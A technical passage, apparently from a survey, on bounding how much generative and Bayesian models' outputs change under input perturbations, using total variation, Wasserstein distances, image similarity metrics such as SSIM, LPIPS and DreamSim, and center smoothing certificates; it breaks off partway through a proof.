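The first step of the derivation doesn't depend on the model. Every event about the output, such as "the mask contains a pedestrian", corresponds to a set of noisy inputs that produce it, so its probability can't change by more than the TV between the two distributions of noisy inputs. Dwork and colleagues list this post-processing property among the useful features of TV.

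The second step compares two Gaussian distributions with the same σ, centred at x and x′. Their probabilities differ most on the set of points closer to x than to x′. The boundary of this set lies halfway between the centres, ε1/2 from each. The set has probability Φ(ε1/(2σ)) under the first distribution and 1 − Φ(ε1/(2σ)) under the second, and subtracting gives the bound.

| Input change ε1 | Largest possible TV |
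|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.040 |
| σ | 0.383 |
| 2σ | 0.683 |
| 4σ | 0.954 |

The bound can be computed without knowing the model's weights, and randomized smoothing uses the same idea to build certificates. However, it applies to the distribution over many noisy runs, not to the output of the original model without noise. The noise can also make the model useless. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a 512 by 512 colour image can have an ℓ2 norm of about 28, so a bound of 0.383 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 28, when pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

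Rare but large changes are also possible when TV is small. If f forecasts up to 100 mm of rain and ε1 = σ, the bound on W1 is 100 · 0.383 = 38.3 mm. A model that jumps from 0 to 100 mm halfway between x and x′ attains this bound.

Adding noise to the output turns a W1 guarantee into a TV guarantee. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) reports that W1 bounds the TV between two distributions once sufficiently smooth noise has blurred both. For Gaussian noise, the formula above implies that the TV after blurring is at most W1/(σ√(2π)). For example, the point masses at 0 and 0.01 have a TV of 1, but adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to both reduces it to 0.04.

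### Lipschitz generators bound earth-mover distance

An image generator or reconstruction network often takes an input y together with random numbers z, and returns G(y, z). Different draws of z produce different outputs for the same y. Suppose that for every fixed z, the output moves by at most L times the change in y. To bound W1, couple the outputs for y and y′ by using the same z for both. Each pair is then at most L · ‖y − y′‖ apart, so the average distance is too, and

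W1 ≤ L · ‖y − y′‖.

TV can be 1 even when the change in y is tiny. For example, let G(y, z) be the point in the plane with coordinates 3y and z. All outputs for one value of y lie on a vertical line, and the outputs for a slightly different y lie on a parallel line that never meets the first. TV can similarly be 1 whenever z has fewer dimensions than the output, because the possible outputs then form a thin surface, and a tiny shift can move it so that it no longer overlaps its original position.

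Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, prove the W1 bound for inputs within a given range, assuming that the derivative of G with respect to y stays below L for every possible z. Such an L always exists if G is continuously differentiable and z comes from a bounded region, but it may not exist if z is Gaussian, because z can then be arbitrarily large. For Gaussian z, they limit the derivative only for z up to some size and obtain the same bound plus a constant that shrinks as that size grows. They also note that a small L makes the generator more regular but limits the distributions it can represent.

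### A Lipschitz condition as a fairness requirement

The fairness requirement of Dwork and colleagues, that similar people should get similar distributions over outcomes, is an early Lipschitz condition on output distributions. Write M(x) for the distribution that a decision procedure assigns to person x, for example over loan advertisements, and d(x, y) for a task-specific distance between two people. The condition is

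TV(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all pairs of people.

This is the robustness definition with L = 1, except that d compares real people instead of an input and its perturbed copy. The best procedure that satisfies the condition is the solution of a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

The paper also bounds how differently such a procedure can treat two groups on average. If d never exceeds 1, the largest possible difference in any outcome's probability equals the earth-mover distance between the groups, with d as the ground distance. Suppose there are two types of applicant at distance 0.2 from each other, and the first type makes up 80% of one group and 30% of the other. Turning one group into the other means moving 50% of people by 0.2, so W1 is 0.1. No procedure that meets the condition can approve the two groups at rates more than 10 percentage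 points apart. This is an instance of the dual form, with the approval probability as the 1-Lipschitz function.

Dwork and colleagues also see a weakness in TV. Because it can't exceed 1, the distance between people must be scaled so that very dissimilar people are close to 1 apart. They suggest a better choice may be the largest absolute logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome. This alternative differs from TV most for rare outcomes. If a perturbation raises the probability of a dangerous output from 0.0001 to 0.01, that change contributes only about 0.01 to TV, but the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6. A limit on the ratio also limits TV, but a limit on TV doesn't limit the ratio, which is infinite if an outcome's probability rises from zero.

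### Bayesian inverse problems

Image reconstruction from a scan is an inverse problem, where the goal is to find the unknown x that caused a noisy measurement y. The Bayesian approach multiplies a prior distribution over x by the likelihood (how probable each x makes the measurement) and rescales the product to sum to 1. The resulting posterior distribution can describe several plausible reconstructions instead of only one.

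Returning a distribution can be more stable than returning the most probable answer. Altekrüger and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown number that is close to either −1 or 1, with equal prior probability. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, changing the measurement from −0.01 to 0.01 moves the most probable value from about −1 to about 1. The posterior probability that the number is near 1 rises only from 0.48 to 0.52, so the total variation distance between the two posteriors is about 0.04 and the earth-mover distance is about 0.08.

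Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that the posterior is locally Lipschitz in the prior and the likelihood under several distances. The Lipschitz constants depend on Z, the average likelihood under the prior when the largest likelihood is scaled to 1. In total variation, the posterior changes by at most 2/Z times the change in the prior.

Suppose, for example, that a medical test is positive for everyone with a disease and for 10% of healthy people. If the prior probability of disease is 1%, Z is 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.1 = 0.109, and a positive result raises the probability to 9.2%. If the prior is 2%, a positive result raises it to 16.9%. The TV is therefore 0.01 between the priors and 0.078 between the posteriors, within the bound of 0.183. If only 1% of healthy people test positive, the posteriors are 50% and 67%, a difference of 0.17. With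 the 1% prior, Z is then about 0.02 and the bound slightly exceeds 1, so it excludes no possible TV.

The results for a changed prior, and the assumptions they require, depend on which distance is used. In the table below, Z is the smaller of the two average likelihoods, K is the Lipschitz constant of the likelihood, and D is the diameter of the set of possible x. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of their ratio.

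| Distance | Bound on the change in the posterior | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2/Z times the change in the prior | none |
| Hellinger | 2/Z times the change in the prior | none |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1/Z times the sum of the divergences in both directions | both priors give zero probability to the same events |
| W1 | (1 + DK)²/Z² times the change in the prior | D and K are finite |

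W1 has the strictest conditions here, but it's sometimes the only informative choice. When x is a function, such as the conductivity of the ground at every location, two slightly different priors often don't overlap. The TV between them is then 1, while W1 can still be small.

A change in the measurement y is more relevant to robustness. Sprungk shows that W1 between the two posteriors is at most a constant times the change in y, as long as y stays within a fixed range. The result mainly assumes that the log-likelihood changes at a limited rate as y changes, and Altekrüger and colleagues note that this is true for Gaussian noise. The analysis covers only bounded likelihoods, which excludes some noise models and measurements with infinitely many dimensions.

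All of these constants grow as the data become more informative, because Z shrinks. Sprungk argues that this sensitivity is real and doesn't come from a loose proof. If a small ball of radius r around the true x holds 0.1% of the prior probability, moving all of that probability to one point on the edge of the ball changes the prior by at most 2r · 0.001 in W1. With very precise data, the posterior concentrates on the true x under the old prior and on a point at distance r under the new one. The posterior then moves at least 500 times as far as the prior, and a smaller ball makes the factor larger.

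Earlier researchers had proved an apparently opposite result, called Bayesian brittleness, in which an arbitrarily small change in the likelihood can produce almost any posterior average. Sprungk attributes the contradiction to different ways of measuring the distance between likelihoods. The brittleness results measure the change over all possible data, so a change can be small overall but drastic at the observed data. Sprungk measures the change at the observed data only. Both results are correct. A claim that Bayesian inference is stable means little unless it specifies the distances used for both the inputs and the posterior.

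### Networks that learn the posterior

A conditional generator can learn to sample from the posterior for any measurement. Training makes its error small on average over measurements, but a patient cares about the error for their own scan. Altekrüger and colleagues bound the error for a single measurement in terms of η, the average W1 between the generated and true posteriors, and n, the number of values in the measurement.

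1. Draw a ball of radius r around the measurement of interest. If measurements in this region are reasonably probable, the error can't be large everywhere in the ball, since the average would then exceed η. So the ball contains some measurement with an error of at most a constant times η/rⁿ.
2. Moving from there back to the measurement of interest changes the generated distribution by at most L · r and the true posterior by at most C · r, where C is the constant from Sprungk's result. By the triangle inequality, the error grows by at most (L + C) · r.
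3. Choosing the best r gives a bound proportional to η^(1/(n+1)).

The bound shrinks slowly as η decreases, especially when n is large. When n = 1, making η 100 times smaller makes the bound 10 times smaller. When n = 10, the same reduction in η lowers the bound by only about a third, and halving the bound would require making η 2,048 times smaller. For a real scan, n is in the thousands or higher.

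The same argument applies to attacks. If an attacker changes the measurement by at most ε1, the distance between the generated distribution and the true posterior for the clean measurement is at most C · ε1 plus the error above. For a perfectly trained generator, the bound is just C · ε1, so an attack can do no more damage than the inverse problem itself allows. This agrees with the trade-off between accuracy and stability in image reconstruction.

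Several assumptions limit the practical value of the theorem. The bound gets worse as the perturbed measurement becomes less probable, and an attacker may well choose an improbable one. Many generators are also trained on the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of W1. Converting between them relies on the inequality W1 ≤ D · TV, which requires a finite diameter D, and Altekrüger and colleagues concede that the outputs of normalizing flows, a common type of generator, don't have one. In their experiment on a two-dimensional problem with 30 measurements, the average W1 fell as the training loss fell. That supports the assumption of a small η in an easy case, but it doesn't test the bound for single measurements. They describe the result as a worst-case bound that is not always practical when the constants are large.

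Hosseini and Huang (2026), in *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, study the case where the likelihood is known and a generator learns the prior from examples, such as past scans. Sprungk's W1 bound for a changed prior requires the likelihood to have a finite Lipschitz constant everywhere, which they say fails for many practical problems, including least squares. They replace this requirement with a local condition and prove that the W1 error of the posterior is at most a constant times the W2 error of the prior.

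W2 is the square root of the least average squared distance, so it gives long moves more weight than W1 does. When 1% of the probability moves by 1,000 units, W1 is 10 and W2 is 100. The new theorem therefore drops one assumption but needs a more accurate prior. The theorem's constant also depends on the measurement and on how much probability the priors place far from the origin. Under further assumptions, Hosseini and Huang bound the error of a prior learned from N examples in d dimensions. The chance that their bound fails shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving that chance in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many examples.

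### Text and other sequences

A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Suppose a perturbation changes each of these distributions by a TV of at most 0.01, whatever the preceding text. We can bound the TV between the distributions of whole texts by generating a clean and a perturbed text side by side, coupling each pair of tokens so that they agree as often as possible. While the two texts are identical, the next token differs with probability at most 0.01. Two 100-token texts therefore match completely with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, so the TV between their distributions is at most 0.634.

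The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If the clean model always writes "a" and the perturbed model independently writes "b" 1% of the time at each token, TV is 0.634 over 100 tokens and exceeds 0.9999 over 1,000. Keeping TV below 0.05 over 100 tokens would require limiting per-token TV to about 0.0005.

TV counts two texts as different whether they differ in one token or in all of them. W1 distinguishes these cases if the ground distance is the number of positions at which the texts differ. In the example, the average number of differing tokens is 1. If both models instead write only "b" after the first "b", the per-token TV is still at most 0.01 and the TV between texts is still 0.634, but W1 is about 37 tokens. A limit on per-token TV therefore does little to limit how much of the later text an early change can alter.

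### Choosing the ground distance

W1 is meaningful only if its ground distance d is. If d is 1 for any two different outcomes, the expected distance under a coupling is the probability that its two outcomes differ, and W1 equals TV. A finer distance can reflect which mistakes matter. For a driving system, someone might set the distance between "car" and "truck" to 0.1 and between "car" and "pedestrian" to 1. Moving 5% of the total probability from "car" to "truck" then gives a W1 of 0.005, and moving it to "pedestrian" gives 0.05. For wind directions, the distance should go around the circle, so that 359° and 1° are 2° apart and not 358°.

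If d is a metric, so is W1, and the triangle inequality links stability to worst-case performance as before. A few extreme outcomes can dominate W1 when d has no upper limit. Capping d, for instance by treating outcomes more than 100 mm apart as exactly 100 mm apart, prevents this and preserves the triangle inequality. Sprungk also mentions capping as a way to get a finite diameter.

### Computing W1

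For outcomes on a line, W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a value at or below each point. For two samples of equal size, W1 can be computed quickly, even with millions of values, by sorting both samples and averaging the absolute differences between values of the same rank. For example, the samples 1, 4, 6 and 7, 2, 4 sort to 1, 4, 6 and 2, 4, 7. The differences are 1, 0 and 1, so W1 is 2/3.

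In general, W1 is the optimal value of a linear program with one variable for each pair of outcomes, representing the probability moved from one to the other. For two distributions with 1,000 outcomes each, the program has a million variables. The two definitions of W1 give bounds that take less computation to check. Any coupling gives an upper bound, and any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound. A valid coupling is therefore enough for a certificate, even if it isn't the best one.

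A point cloud is a set of points in space, such as the output of a laser scanner or of a model that generates 3D shapes. If two clouds have the same number of points and all points have equal weight, W1 is the average distance between matched points under the one-to-one matching that makes this average smallest. Finding that matching is the same assignment problem as for detected boxes. Standard exact methods take time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so ten times as many points can take a thousand times as long.

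The Chamfer distance is a popular shortcut that averages the distance from each point to the nearest point of the other cloud. It needs no matching, but it doesn't account for how many points lie in each place. If one cloud has three points at 0 and one at 10, and the other has one at 0 and three at 10, the Chamfer distance is 0 while W1 is 5. Another shortcut projects both clouds onto many random lines and averages the one-dimensional W1 values. Projection never increases distances, so the average is a lower bound on W1. A large average therefore shows a large change, but W1 can still be large when the average is small.

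Sampling adds another source of error when the distributions come from a generator. Altekrüger and colleagues cite a rate of n^(−1/d) for approximating a distribution in d dimensions by n samples, which is slow when d is large. Even two sets of samples from the same unperturbed model will have a positive W1. An experimenter should measure this baseline and attribute only the excess to the perturbation. TV computed directly from samples is useless for continuous outputs, because two finite samples almost never share a point, so their TV is 1 even if they come from the same distribution.

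## Pixel, total variation and deep-feature distances between images

The earth-mover distance between two distributions over images needs a ground distance between individual images. A robustness test for a model that returns a single image, such as a reconstructed scan or a generated photograph, also needs a distance between images. Some distances add up differences between pixels, while others compare the features a neural network computes from the two images. In all examples, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

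### Pixel distances and PSNR

Let a and b be two images with n pixel values each, and let u = a − b be their difference. The two basic distances are

L1 = Σ |u_i| and L2 = √(Σ u_i²).

The L1 and L2 distances between images are both metrics, but L2 gives large changes more weight. Changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each gives the same L1 distance as changing one pixel by 1, but the L2 distance is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second.

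Neither L1 nor L2 depends on where the changed pixels are. If 100 pixels turn from black to white, L1 is 100 and L2 is 10, whether the pixels are scattered across the image or form a solid 10 by 10 block. Blur also looks like a large change to people but barely changes L2, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

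Small shifts can cause the opposite problem, because both distances compare only pixels at the same position. If a 512 by 512 image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes by 1 and L1 is 262,144, the largest value possible. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) describes a one-pixel shift as imperceptible to viewers.

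The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses L2 in decibels. With MSE = L2²/n, the mean squared error,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE).

A higher PSNR means more similar images, and identical images have an infinite PSNR, so it isn't a distance. For images of one size, it ranks pairs exactly as L2 does and has the same weaknesses. The triangle inequality applies only after PSNR is converted back to root mean squared error. Suppose a clean reconstruction has a PSNR of 40 dB against the true image, and a perturbed reconstruction has 40 dB against the clean one. With pixel values from 0 to 1, each PSNR corresponds to an error of 0.01, so the perturbed reconstruction's error against the true image is at most 0.02, which guarantees a PSNR of at least about 34 dB.

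### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same place in both images and averages the results. According to Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, it takes luminance, contrast and structure into account. Write μ for the mean of a patch, σ² for its variance and σ_ab for the covariance between the two patches. The usual formula is

SSIM = [(2μ_a μ_b + C1) / (μ_a² + μ_b² + C1)] · [(2σ_ab + C2) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + C2)],

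where C1 = 0.0001 and C2 = 0.0009 prevent division by zero.

A uniform brightness shift changes only the luminance factor of SSIM, and its effect depends on how bright the patch already is. Adding 0.1 to a patch with a mean of 0.5 gives an SSIM of 0.98, but adding it to a patch with a mean of 0.05 gives 0.60, although PSNR is 20 dB in both cases.

The right factor makes the effect of noise depend on the texture underneath. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 lowers the SSIM of a flat patch to 0.50. In a patch whose own standard deviation is 0.3, the same noise lowers it only to 0.995. This is plausible as a model of vision, since grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass. But SSIM is a poor measure of similarity when image content moves. The shifted stripes score close to −1, the lowest possible value, and Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for geometric distortions.

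One minus SSIM is symmetric and is zero only for identical images, but it violates the triangle inequality. For uniform patches with values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the direct distance from 0.5 to 0.7 is 0.054, while the two steps through 0.6 add up to 0.028.

### Image total variation distance

The image total variation distance adds up the jumps between neighbouring pixels in the difference image:

TVD(a, b) = Σ |u_i − u_j|,

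where the sum runs over all pairs of pixels that are next to each other in a row or column. For colour images, Kumar and Goldstein add the jumps in the red, green and blue channels.

The distance is symmetric because reversing the sign of u leaves every jump the same size. It also obeys the triangle inequality because a − c is the sum of a − b and b − c, so the size of each jump in a − c is at most the sum of the sizes of the two corresponding jumps.

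The total variation distance between images is only a pseudometric, because a uniform brightness shift doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels and so gives a distance of zero. The shift can differ between colour channels, so adding 0.1 to every blue value makes the picture bluer but also gives a distance of zero. Adding any positive multiple of the L1 distance would turn this distance into a metric.

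The largest possible value for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs, is twice the 5,766 that Kumar and Goldstein give. Their figure assumes that no jump exceeds 1, but u can range from −1 to 1, so a jump can be as large as 2. For a black and white checkerboard and its inverse, every jump is 2 because u alternates between 1 and −1.

#### Scattered noise against a compact lesion

When some pixels change by 1 and the rest stay the same, the total variation distance counts the neighbouring pairs in which only one pixel changed. It therefore measures the length of the changed region's outline and ignores the area inside. Away from the image border, 100 isolated changed pixels give a distance of 400, because each has four unchanged neighbours, while a solid 10 by 10 block gives only 40, with ten pairs along each side.

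| Change | L1 | L2 | Image total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 isolated pixels | 100 | 10 | 400 |
| One 10 by 10 block | 100 | 10 | 40 |

If the block is a lesion on a scan and a reconstruction deletes it, the distance is a tenth of what 100 stray pixels would cause. The gap widens for larger blocks because a square's outline grows in proportion to its side, while its area grows with the side squared. Deleting a 100 by 100 region of 10,000 pixels scores 400, the same as 100 stray pixels.

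Noise in real images usually affects every pixel slightly. Suppose a 512 by 512 scan has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The noise then differs between neighbouring pixels by about 1.13/255 on average, which adds up to a total variation of about 2,300 over the 523,264 pairs of neighbours. Even removing a white square that almost fills the scan would score only about 2,000. The noise also scores higher than the 10 by 10 lesion under L1, at about 820 against 100, but lower under L2, at 2 against 10, because squaring gives tiny changes little weight.

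Moving a lesion slightly can also score as a larger change than deleting it. Moving the 10 by 10 lesion sideways by one pixel changes two strips, each 1 pixel wide and 10 long. Each strip has an outline of 22, so the move scores 44, while deleting the lesion scores 40, the length of its own outline. For any solid square wider than one pixel, a one-pixel sideways move scores four more than deletion.

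The distance also does not distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one. Brightening the right half of a black 512 by 512 image to white creates one jump of 1 in each row, for a total of 512. A smooth ramp from black on the left to white on the right creates 511 small jumps per row that add up to 1, so its total is also 512. The L1 distance from the black image is the same in both cases.

Kumar and Goldstein call the distance "a good measure of perceptual similarity for images" but cite no study with viewers. The formula partly supports the claim, because it separates scattered noise from a solid block, which L1 and L2 cannot do. It suits applications where grain is objectionable and a slight change in overall brightness is harmless. As a general claim, though, it seems wrong. A viewer looking at the content of a picture would hardly judge a missing lesion to be a smaller change than noise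 of one grey level, or than the same lesion moved by one pixel. A low value means that the error is smooth or has a short outline, and a small missing object has a short outline.

### LPIPS

Distances based on neural networks try to compare what the pixels depict. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses a network that has already learned another task, such as classifying photographs. Despite the word "similarity", a lower value means that the images are more alike. The calculation has five steps:

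1. Run both images through the network and record the features (the numbers that it computes) at several layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, with one number per channel at every position. The five layers of AlexNet, a small image classifier, have 1,152 channels in total.
2. At every position, divide the list of channel values by its length, so that the squares of the new values add up to 1.
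3. Subtract the values for one image from those for the other, and multiply each channel's difference by a non-negative weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

Written out, with ŷ for the normalised features, w for the weights and H_l by W_l for the size of layer l's grid,

LPIPS(a, b) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) · Σ_positions ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_a − ŷ_b)‖²,

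where ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position they hold (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other. Both vectors have length 5, so dividing by length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by −0.2 and 0.2. The squared differences add up to 0.08 if both channels have weight 1, or 0.04 if one has weight 0 instead. If this is the only one of 100 positions where the images differ, the layer contributes an average of 0.0008 or 0.0004.

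Several of these steps discard information. Normalisation removes the overall strength of the response, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as identical. A zero weight removes a channel. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to people's judgements about pairs of distorted images, and about half of the weights in their AlexNet version were zero. The share of zero weights falls from 80% in the first layer to 28% in the last.

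Averaging over positions can give small details little weight, as pixel accuracy does. With weights of 1 and no negative features, a position can contribute at most 2 before averaging. A deleted lesion that affects 1% of a layer's positions therefore adds at most 0.02 to the distance for that layer. This problem is smaller in deep layers, where the same lesion affects more positions because each position depends on a larger part of the image.

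Zhang and colleagues compared SSIM with deep features from BiGAN, an image-generation network, on distorted image patches. Pairs that were close under SSIM but far apart under the deep features generally contained some blur. Correlated noise also tended to count as a smaller change under the deep features than under SSIM.

Small shifts remain a problem for LPIPS. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, a one-pixel shift reversed which of two images LPIPS rated closer to a reference, while no participant changed their mind. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) estimated that LPIPS passes the level of a visible change when a photograph moves about 0.05 degrees of visual angle, compared with 0.23 degrees for their viewers. Shifts affect older measures more. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic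 Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), a two-pixel shift lowered the scores of two of them by about 18 points on a test of noticeable differences, while two versions of LPIPS lost 7 and 3.

### Squaring and the triangle inequality

LPIPS is not a metric, because it squares the differences between normalised features, and squared differences can violate the triangle inequality. With feature values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the squared difference between the first and last is 0.04, but the squared differences between neighbouring values add up to only 0.02.

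The relaxed inequality with γ = 2 follows from a line of algebra. For any two steps p and q,

(p + q)² = 2p² + 2q² − (p − q)² ≤ 2(p² + q²).

LPIPS multiplies the squared difference in each feature by a non-negative number and adds the results, which preserves the inequality. In the example, 4 equals 2 · (1 + 1), so no smaller γ works for squared differences in general.

Taking the square root of LPIPS restores the ordinary triangle inequality. If we stack the weighted features from all layers and positions into one vector, dividing each entry by √(H_l W_l), LPIPS is the squared L2 distance between two such vectors, and its square root is the L2 distance. In the example, the square roots give 2 ≤ 1 + 1. But the square root is only a pseudometric, because different images can have the same weighted features.

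The square root of LPIPS ranks pairs of images as LPIPS does, so it agrees with people equally often about which of two images is closer. It can also give tighter bounds. If one step has an LPIPS of 0.1 and the next has 0.4, the relaxed inequality limits the LPIPS across both steps to 2 · 0.5 = 1.0. Adding the roots and squaring gives a limit of (0.316 + 0.632)² = 0.9. The two bounds are equal when the steps are equal, and otherwise the root gives the tighter one. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) argues that the relaxed inequality makes certificates for perceptual distances too loose.

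It helps to check which version of LPIPS a paper uses. *R-LPIPS* describes it in words as a Euclidean distance between deep features, but gives a formula for the squared distance.

#### Cosine distance

Many feature distances compare only the directions of two vectors. Cosine distance is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so the distance between them is 1. The vector (1, 1) is 45 degrees from each, a distance of 0.293, so the two steps through it add up to 0.586, which is less than the direct distance.

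Squaring is again the cause, because the squared L2 distance between vectors scaled to length 1 is 2(1 − cos θ), twice the cosine distance. Cosine distance therefore obeys the relaxed inequality with γ = 2. A smaller constant would fail for small angles. For two equal steps of θ, the direct distance is 2cos²(θ/2) times the sum of the steps, which approaches 2 times the sum as θ shrinks.

The square root of cosine distance obeys the ordinary triangle inequality. In the example, the direct distance is still 1 and the steps are 0.541 each. Kumar and Goldstein also use angular distance, θ/π, which makes the direct distance 0.5 and each step 0.25. Both are pseudometrics, because a vector and its double have the same direction and are therefore at distance 0.

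### DreamSim

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue in *DreamSim* that LPIPS works at the level of pixels and patches and misses differences in layout, pose and content. Their own distance, DreamSim, joins the outputs of three large networks, CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, into one vector per image and takes the cosine distance between vectors. CLIP and its open-source version, OpenCLIP, learned to match images with captions, while DINO learned from images without labels. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the networks to fit people's judgements about which of two images is more like a reference.

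DreamSim's formula has no grid of positions, so the vector has to encode any information about location. *DiffSim* (2024) notes that CLIP and DINO reduce an image to 768 numbers, which favours its category over fine-grained appearance. A 512 by 512 colour image has 1,024 times as many values. Any continuous function that compresses images this much gives some different images the same vector, so DreamSim is zero for some pairs of different images. Like any cosine distance, it obeys only the relaxed triangle inequality, but its square root is a pseudometric.

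Compression can help when exact positions don't matter. Two photographs of different parts of the same gravel path look alike, although their pixels don't match. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of crops from original textures with pairs of one original crop and one generated image. DreamSim rated the original pairs as closest more consistently than LPIPS did.

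The evidence on small details is mixed. Fu and colleagues find that DreamSim gives heavy weight to foreground objects but is also sensitive to colour and layout. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) warns that CLIP similarity may miss small objects and medical abnormalities. That warning concerns CLIP alone, not DreamSim's adjusted combination of models, but DreamSim might also miss a faint lesion because it is not an obvious foreground object. Relying on DreamSim for medical images would be risky without testing whether it detects the deletion of small objects and abnormalities.

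### Four changes under every distance

This example uses a 100 by 100 grey image with a background of 0.2 and a 10 by 10 lesion of 0.7. The four changes, each made separately, are adding 0.1 to every pixel, shifting the picture one pixel to the right, raising 100 isolated background pixels by 0.5, and replacing the lesion with background. SSIM here uses 7 by 7 windows with equal weights. The raised pixels are spaced so that no window contains two of them, or one of them and part of the lesion.

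The deletion never scores as a larger change than the noise. L1, L2 and PSNR give the two equal scores, while SSIM and image total variation distance score the noise as far worse. SSIM stays at 0.97 after the deletion because only 256 of the 8,836 windows overlap the lesion. The entries for LPIPS and DreamSim give only a direction, and a dash means neither the formula nor the studies above establish one.

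| Distance | Brightness shift | One-pixel translation | Scattered noise | Deleted lesion | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 50 | metric |
| L2 | 10 | 2.2 | 5 | 5 | metric |
| PSNR (higher is closer) | 20 dB | 33 dB | 26 dB | 26 dB | not a distance |
| SSIM (higher is closer) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.97 | one minus SSIM is not a metric |
| Image total variation distance | 0 | 22 | 200 | 20 | pseudometric |
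| LPIPS | – | more sensitive than viewers (Alabau-Bosque and colleagues) | smaller than under SSIM if correlated (Zhang and colleagues, BiGAN features) | – | not a metric; its root is a pseudometric |
| DreamSim | – | – | – | possibly missed (*Rethinking Communication Metrics*, on CLIP) | not a metric; its root is a pseudometric |

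## Certified bounds in any output distance: center smoothing

Adding noise to the input bounds how far any model's output distribution can move in total variation. Users usually want a single output, though, and a bound on how far it can move in a distance that suits the task, such as IoU or LPIPS. Center smoothing (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) provides both. It extends randomized smoothing, a technique for classifiers that runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the results.

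### Randomized smoothing for a classifier

Take a classifier and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of its input x. The smoothed classifier returns the class that comes up most often. Let p be the probability of that class. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that for any x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε of x, the same class still has a probability of at least

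Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

The noisy inputs that produce the class form a set with probability p. The proof uses the worst such set, the one that loses the most probability when the centre of the noise moves from x to x′. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x′. For the set to have probability p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x in the direction of x′. Its distance from x′ in that direction is smaller by ε, which gives the formula.

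With p = 0.99 and ε = σ, the class keeps a probability of at least 0.908. The total variation bound for the same noise, 0.383, guarantees only 0.607 because it does not depend on p. The class stays in the majority as long as ε is below the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5.

In practice p must be estimated from samples, and the number of samples limits the radius. If the classifier gives 1,000 noisy copies the same class, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, for a radius of 2.46σ. Even with 100,000 copies in the same class, the radius is only 3.81σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples per image, which comes to over 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 images of a standard ImageNet test.

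The proof does not require the output to be a class. The bound holds for any yes-or-no question about the output, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing certifies the average of any bounded function. For center smoothing, the question is whether the output lies within a distance R of some fixed output.

### From a majority vote to a ball

A vote is useless when almost every noisy copy produces a slightly different mask. For numerical outputs, one can take the mean instead, as *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) does for models that return a single number. But a set of boxes has no obvious mean. Means are also sensitive to outliers. If 99 outputs are 0 and one is 1,000, the mean is 10.

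Center smoothing replaces the vote with a ball, the set of all outputs within some distance of a centre. Given the original (base) model f, the smoothed model f̄ returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the probability of f's noisy outputs. In the example, that ball has its centre at 0 and a radius of 0, and changing the outlier to a million would not change the ball.

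The guarantee needs a second ball. Let R be a radius such that, for every x′ within ε1 of x, the ball of radius R around f̄(x) contains more than half of the outputs that noise around x′ produces. Then

d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R.

The proof has three steps:

1. By definition, the smallest ball for x′, which has its centre at f̄(x′), contains at least half of the noisy outputs for x′. The ball around f̄(x) contains more than half of them. The two shares add up to more than 1, so the balls must have some output y in common.
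2. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two centres is at most the distance from f̄(x) to y plus the distance from y to f̄(x′), which is at most the sum of the two radii.
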